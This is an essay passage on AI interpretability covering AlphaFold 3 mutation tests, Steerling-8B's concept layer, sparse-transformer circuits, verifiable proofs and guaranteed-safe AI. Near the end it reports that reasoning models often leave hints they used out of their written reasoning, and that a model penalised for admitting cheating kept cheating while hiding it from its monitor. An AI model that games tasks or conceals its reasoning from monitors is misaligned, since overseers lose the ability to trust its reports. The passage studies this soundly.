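Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by damaging proteins in ways whose effects a chemist could predict. They used AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. One test protein, CDK2, binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place, had each program predict where ATP would go, and ran physical simulations for comparison.

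| Change to the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four programs put ATP in the right place |
| Side chains removed | 42% | All four kept ATP in nearly the same position |
| Site filled with bulky side chains | 0% | Two left ATP entirely in the site, and the others still favoured it |
| Each amino acid replaced by a very different one | 0% | ATP stayed in the original site |

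Removing the side chains is a weak test because ATP could often stay bound without them. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. Some of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. When Masters and colleagues repeated the changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. A high confidence score did not reliably rule out the problem.

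One likely reason is that the search for related sequences still finds the same relatives after 11 changes in a long chain, and all of them bind ATP. The programs were still somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar molecule so that it could no longer bind, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket, and one of the other programs moved it at once.

For ordinary proteins, the black-box method is still far better. When given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places over 93% of molecules correctly on a standard test, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program. The physical method is more useful for unfamiliar cases, as physical weather models were for some storms unlike those in the training data.

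Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed whole proteins instead of binding sites. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single chains. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a trustworthy prediction. AlphaFold 3 also barely responded to mutations known to make 15 proteins switch to a different shape.

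Feldman and colleagues did not make the 200 altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows exactly what shapes they would take, if any. But most are very unlikely to keep their shape after so much deliberate damage. The results for the 15 shape-switching proteins are firmer, because earlier experiments had established what those mutations do.

Feldman and colleagues' criticism of the confidence scores is less convincing in one respect. AlphaFold 3 picked the best of its own five predictions only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But when it chose wrongly, its choice scored on average only about 0.01 below the best prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, so the five predictions were usually almost equally good. They also found that confidence was higher for proteins that resembled something in the training data. Confidence should be higher for such proteins if the program really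 is more accurate on them.

Evidence also suggests that AlphaFold learned more than how to copy the structures of related proteins. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* describes a test in which AlphaFold 2 received candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences. It ranked the candidates more accurately than any of the ranking methods entered in CASP14. The network must therefore have learned something general about what a correctly folded protein looks like.

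These findings are compatible because almost all the structures in the Protein Data Bank are of stable proteins. Laboratories cannot measure the structure of a protein that falls apart. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in that archive. It can therefore learn a great deal about how folded proteins look from data with hardly any examples of mutations that prevent folding. Similarly, the pneumonia records contained few asthmatic patients who had gone without prompt care.

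A simple physical quantity, exposure to water, can supply some of what current predictors miss. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares how much a mutation deforms each part of a protein with how much it changes that part's exposure to water. The two are clearly related (a correlation of about 0.6), even for mutations with large effects, which current predictors do not consistently capture.

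### Laboratory checks, and where users skip them

Opacity is easier to tolerate here than in a court or a bank because experiments can show that a prediction is wrong before anyone relies on it. A drug company that uses AlphaFold to choose a molecule still has to make the molecule, measure whether it binds, and test it in animals and people. The research organisation Biohub (2026) announced that it had used its own network, ESMFold2, to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and that the designs worked in the laboratory. Other laboratories can check Biohub's own claim by making and testing the same proteins.

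Most predictions will never get such a check. Biohub's online atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that DeepMind and its partners recently added almost two million predicted complexes to the AlphaFold database. People who look up a structure there usually have only the confidence score to judge it by. Relying on that score is often reasonable for a natural protein with many known relatives.

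The risk is greater when someone uses a predictor to judge a mutation. Suppose a researcher finds an unfamiliar mutation in a patient, predicts the structure with and without it, and sees no difference. She might conclude that the mutation is harmless, but AlphaFold 3 often predicts no difference even when the protein would fall apart. Feldman and colleagues recommend comparing its prediction with those of programs trained on stability measurements and of ESMFold, an earlier program that works without related sequences and is more sensitive to mutations. Masters and colleagues suggest looking for overlapping atoms and running physical simulations.

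Secrecy can prevent outsiders from finding such faults. DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights confidential and now releases them only for certain non-commercial uses. Five drug companies have since trained an open alternative, OpenFold3, on more than 20,000 of their private structures. Inc. Russia reports that the retrained model made highly accurate predictions for over half of 1,056 test cases, up from about a third before the training, but independent researchers cannot freely test it.

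Even a careful laboratory finds only some of a predictor's mistakes. If a company asks a predictor to rank 10,000 possible drugs and tests the top 50, it will learn which of those 50 don't bind, but it won't learn that number 6,000 does unless it also tests a random sample of the low-ranked molecules.

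## Language models

Language models write text, answer questions, translate and program. Their answers often take a lot of work to check. A biologist can test a predicted protein in the laboratory, and Stockfish's programmers can play another 40,000 games, but someone who asks for a summary of a long contract can check it only by reading the contract. For most of these jobs, no white-box system performs nearly as well, so Rudin's proposed rule for models of equal accuracy would not apply.

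Researchers have looked for ways to make language models somewhat more readable without making them less capable. Some build models with a stage that people can read, or with so few connections that people can trace them. Others leave the model opaque and use it to write output that a person or another program can check.

### Why grammars and rules fell short

Researchers began with hand-written rules. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using six grammar rules and 250 words. Extending such programs to ordinary text proved much harder. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave one reason in 1960, using the sentence "The box was in the pen" from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box can't fit in a writing pen. Grammar rules don't include that fact,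 and a programmer who added it would then have to add the sizes of everything else. Cyc's staff were still writing down facts of this kind after four decades.

Hand-written rules worked in small artificial settings. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table. For unrestricted text, methods that learned from large collections of writing overtook rules, in line with the bitter lesson.

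A modern language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models generate text from left to right. The network scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would continue the text, the program adds one of the high-scoring tokens, and the process repeats. Almost all these networks are transformers, which alternate between layers of ordinary units and "attention" layers that copy information from one token's position to another's. Nobody supplies a grammar, and whatever the network has learned about grammar is spread over billions of weights.

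### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a network where each number stands for something people have named, and later stages can use only those numbers. Researchers introduced the idea for classification in 2020. In a program that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, one network might estimate the size of any bone spurs and the width of the joint, and a simple formula would turn these estimates into a grade. If a doctor sees that the program has reported bone spurs where there are none, they can correct that number and get a new grade.

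The scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a network gives bone spurs a score of 0.7 in men and 0.9 in women because this improves the final grades. The formula then uses the patient's sex, although the doctor sees only the words "bone spurs". Training encourages leakage whenever the extra information makes the answers more accurate.

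### How Steerling-8B works

The company Guide Labs has built the largest language model of this kind. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (23 February 2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary opaque transformer with 32 layers. At each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. Most models would convert this list directly into scores for the next token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

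*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The part *k* comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and *u* comes from 101,196 concepts that the model found during training and that nobody had named in advance. The remainder is *ε*. The last step of the model only multiplies and adds, so every token's score splits exactly into contributions from these parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

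An invented example shows how the score for the token "risk" might break down:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Risk and Danger" (named) | +1.2 |
| "Investing and Capital Markets" (named) | +0.9 |
| Other named concepts | +0.4 |
| Unnamed concepts | +4.5 |
| Leftover | +1.0 |
| Total | +8.0 |

Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with blanks and filling them in any order. It was trained to predict tokens that had been blanked out, so a blank is a familiar input that stands for missing information. Comparing a word in the prompt with a blank therefore helps show how much that word mattered. SHAP, by contrast, may test a credit model on descriptions of applicants who could not exist.

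### Where the concept names came from

Guide Labs trained the model on about 1.35 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. It needed concept labels for 11 billion passages, far too many for people to write, so it built an automated system called Atlas. A language model named the concepts and a smaller network tagged each passage, so the labels that make the model readable come from opaque models.

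Guide Labs had human reviewers check a sample of 100 concepts. The reviewers saw the words that were unusually common in passages with a given tag and judged whether they belonged to a recognisable idea. The words did in 55% of responses, and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, reviewers rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Atlas's names are apparently as good as a person's, but some concepts don't correspond to a clear idea.

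The developers also tried to limit leakage. Early in training, they replaced the model's concept estimates with the Atlas labels, which cannot carry hidden information. They gradually replaced a smaller share of the estimates, and none by the end, because the model would not have labels when people used it. A penalty for wrong estimates continued through most of the later training, but it does not rule out leakage.

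### What the readable stage cost

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six ordinary models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The last column of the table is calculated from Guide Labs' figures and leaves out GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Training computation (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average, seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
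| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The report's claim that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the others on average is roughly right. Its claim that the model beats those with comparable training budgets holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which had a similar budget and also works by filling in blanks, scores ten points higher. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, and Guide Labs had added mathematics to the last phase of training after an early version did badly on it. All the models in the table are small and well behind the leading systems of 2026.

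These comparisons mix the effect of the concept stage with differences in data and budget. A better experiment in the same report trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept stage. The models with it did slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with the amount of computation. But the largest models without it used about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while Steerling-8B used 760 times as many. The claim that the concept stage reduces performance by a small fixed amount at large scale is therefore still an extrapolation.

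### Whether the concepts drive the output

A sceptical response to the announcement, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that Guide Labs had trained the model on the same signals people would later use to inspect it. Such training could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions.

Part of this objection fails because each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score. Deleting "Risk and Danger" in the example would therefore lower the score of "risk" by exactly 1.2. LIME and SHAP cannot offer that fidelity. But the concept's name may still be inaccurate, and its exact contribution doesn't explain how the 32 opaque layers produced the concept.

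It is also unclear how much the named concepts contribute to the model's predictions. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. In the invented example, the combined share is 87.5%, although the named concepts supply only 31% of the score. People can try to interpret an unnamed concept from the passages that activate it, as Elhadri and colleagues did for the features of XNNTab, but such an interpretation is post hoc.

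In February, Guide Labs reported that deleting the leftover part from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The June report describes a harder test, in which the developers trained a smaller model without the leftover part. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most plausible of four continuations and guessing would get 25%, this model got about 31% right, compared with 36% for the usual design. The developers kept the leftover part because the model lost too much ability without it.

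If the concepts drive the output, turning one up should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this with 72 concepts after the main phase of training, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Turning up a concept made it more prominent than describing it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active no matter how far the developers turned them up. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. This raised the scores to 1.25 for prominence and 1.06 for writing quality, which made the method about as good overall as describing the concept in the prompt had been. The model became easier to control, but because the developers trained for this directly, the improvement is weaker evidence that the concepts had been driving its ordinary output.

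A more basic limit is that most of the concepts are topics. When someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model advises spreading the money and lists concepts such as risk, investing, speculative trading and addressing the reader as "you". It could well list the same topics for bad advice. Unlike MYCIN's rules, which let a doctor check each step from the findings to the drug, a list of topics contains no steps to check.

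The link between outputs and training data is even looser. The February announcement described tracing an output to the data that "drove" it, while the June report claims only to find passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model's whole computation readable. The problem is that a typical unit in a language model takes part in many unrelated computations. They expected a network with very few connections would have to keep its computations separate.

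After each adjustment of the weights during training, the program kept only the largest ones in each table and set the rest to zero. It started with all the weights in use and kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end, so a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights would keep about 4,200 of its 4.2 million.

The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only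 the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. If the copied number is positive, the model closes with a double mark.

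Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model treats any average above 0.1 as a nested list. Two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, which is correct, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, and the model would close the list wrongly. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit, before they had seen the model fail this way, that long lists would cause this mistake, and long lists did cause it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

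The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and understanding each one took a researcher about a day. They only partly understood the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. In more complex tasks, several ideas still shared the same units.

The computation required is a bigger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Guide Labs reported needing far less extra computation, but it made only the last stage of its model readable.

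Gao and colleagues therefore hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they switched the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They also suggest building sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn what patterns to look for in larger systems.

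### Circuits that look right but are not

A small, sensible-looking circuit may still misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on the third.

Drori then set a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would learn this from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. The search had apparently built a mechanism that the model never used, by switching off enough of the network.

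Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", matching the first name. In the sentences used to find the circuit, the two people always had opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that was almost always wrong on these sentences, and so gave a clear and simple but false account of the model.

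Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set the disabled parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits, so the result may look worse for OpenAI's work than it is. With averages, however, even choosing between "he" and "she" took a circuit of around 100 nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one weight at a time rather than choosing tasks. They switch a weight off, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short program that describes those places. One weight, for instance, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a description, they restore the weight only where the description applies. The description passes if this recovers at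 least three quarters of what the model lost and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than a quarter. They accept a description only if it passes reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| The same design without sparsity (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model (general text) | 0.4% |

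The two story models give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Sparsity helps a great deal, but even in the best case about 85% of the working weights have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Programs and proofs that can be checked

In that study, an opaque language model wrote short programs, and a test on new text determined which ones to keep. Nobody had to understand the model. The same approach works wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right, no matter who or what suggested it.

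Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, uses language models to improve programs. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores each new version. Language models then propose changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. A mathematician can confirm with algebra that the new method works.

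It also produced a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Engineers can read the formula, predict what it will do and correct it. An opaque model thus produced a white-box formula, much as GAMformer, an opaque network, produces readable curves for tabular data.

AlphaEvolve needs a scoring program and improves only what that program measures. If the score for a data centre counted finished jobs but ignored delays, the highest-scoring formula might leave some jobs waiting for days. Engineers could spot this problem in a few lines of code, but much less easily in a 50,000-line program that no person wrote.

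Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small, well-tested program can confirm every step. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by searching for Lean proofs. The checker rejects any proof with a wrong step, so people can trust a proof that passes without knowing how the system found it or even being able to follow it.

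However, the checker confirms only the statement it is given. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation would have led to a correct proof of the wrong statement. The same can happen with software. Suppose a company wants a proven program for sorting lists, and specifies that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the company also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. The gap is easy to notice for sorting, but few people could write a complete specification of a good medical consultation.

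### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such proofs to systems that act in the world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it will not

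For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin, meals and time change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that blood sugar almost never falls dangerously low. The program controlling the pump could be an opaque network, because doctors would rely on the proof that it meets the specification rather than on reading the network.

The proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model for an insulin pump leaves out the fact that exercise lowers blood sugar, the proof remains valid in the model, but a patient who goes for a run may collapse. If the specification sets no upper limit on blood sugar, a pump that never delivers insulin would pass. Proofs of this kind seem most useful for machines whose surroundings engineers can already describe well. A system that gives advice to people would need a world model that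 predicts how they react, and nobody knows how to write one.

Still, the remaining opacity would be easier to deal with, because people would have to read and criticise a world model and a specification, both of which can be explicit, instead of billions of weights. Doctors could notice that exercise was missing from the model, much as they recognised what was wrong with the asthma rule. They could also test the model against patients' records before anyone used the pump.

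### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are a convenient source of explanations because they are in plain language and take no extra work to produce. They are also more closely tied to the answer than a LIME explanation is, since the model uses them as input for what it writes next. But the network also computes a great deal that never appears in the text.

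Guide Labs' technical report of June 2026 is pessimistic about written reasoning. It points out that ordinary training does not tie this reasoning to the model's internal computation, so a model can write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in another way. Guide Labs sells an alternative and has an interest in this conclusion, but experiments at larger developers suggest the same thing. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

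A language model's written reasoning can still help people catch its misconduct. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a second language model monitored a model that was solving programming tasks, and caught much more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then trained the first model with a penalty for reasoning that mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Later that year, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described this kind of monitoring as useful but fragile, because changes in training could make it stop working.

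When a monitor finds a plan to cheat in a language model's text, that is good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing is weak evidence that all is well. Gao and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on the text. They would train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception, but have not yet done so.

### Using opaque models only where people can check them

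One cautious policy would allow opaque language models only for outputs that someone can check. A company could use them to write proofs that Lean can verify, programs that come with tests, or answers whose sources a reader can look up. It could not use them to give unsupervised medical advice or to decide which asylum claims are credible. This policy would keep some of the most valuable uses without requiring anyone to understand the model.

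Taken strictly, though, it would rule out many uses that people find valuable. A traveller who uses a language model to read a menu in Japanese can't check the translation, and a student practising French conversation can't check every correction. Holm's argument about low stakes applies here, because an occasional mistake does little harm and the alternative is often no help. In medicine, a ban could leave people in places without doctors worse off if the model's imperfect advice were better than what they could otherwise get. London would measure that in trials.

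Checking a random sample of a language model's output can catch some errors when checking all of it is impractical. Suppose an agency uses a model to translate 10,000 documents and has people check 150 of them at random. If 2% of the translations contain a serious error, the checkers can expect to find about three, enough to show that there is a problem. If only one translation has a disastrous error, they have a 1.5% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works much better for common errors that are individually tolerable, such as awkward phrasing in a product manual, than for rare, disastrous ones, such as a mistake in dosage instructions.

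People also don't always check a model's output, even when they can. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked up the cases in minutes. A rule that permits opaque models wherever checking is possible would have permitted this use, so it would also need to make a named person responsible for checking.

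The case for white-box methods is most persuasive for language models that act without waiting for approval, by sending payments, changing records or running programs on other people's computers. A person can throw away a bad draft, but a payment may be impossible to recover. Requiring approval for every step would remove much of the benefit of automation. A company could instead let the model act freely within limits set by hand-written rules, such as a maximum payment and a fixed list of recipients. People can read those rules even though they can't read the model, and it is fairly easy to write down what counts as an acceptable payment, unlike an acceptable translation or diagnosis.
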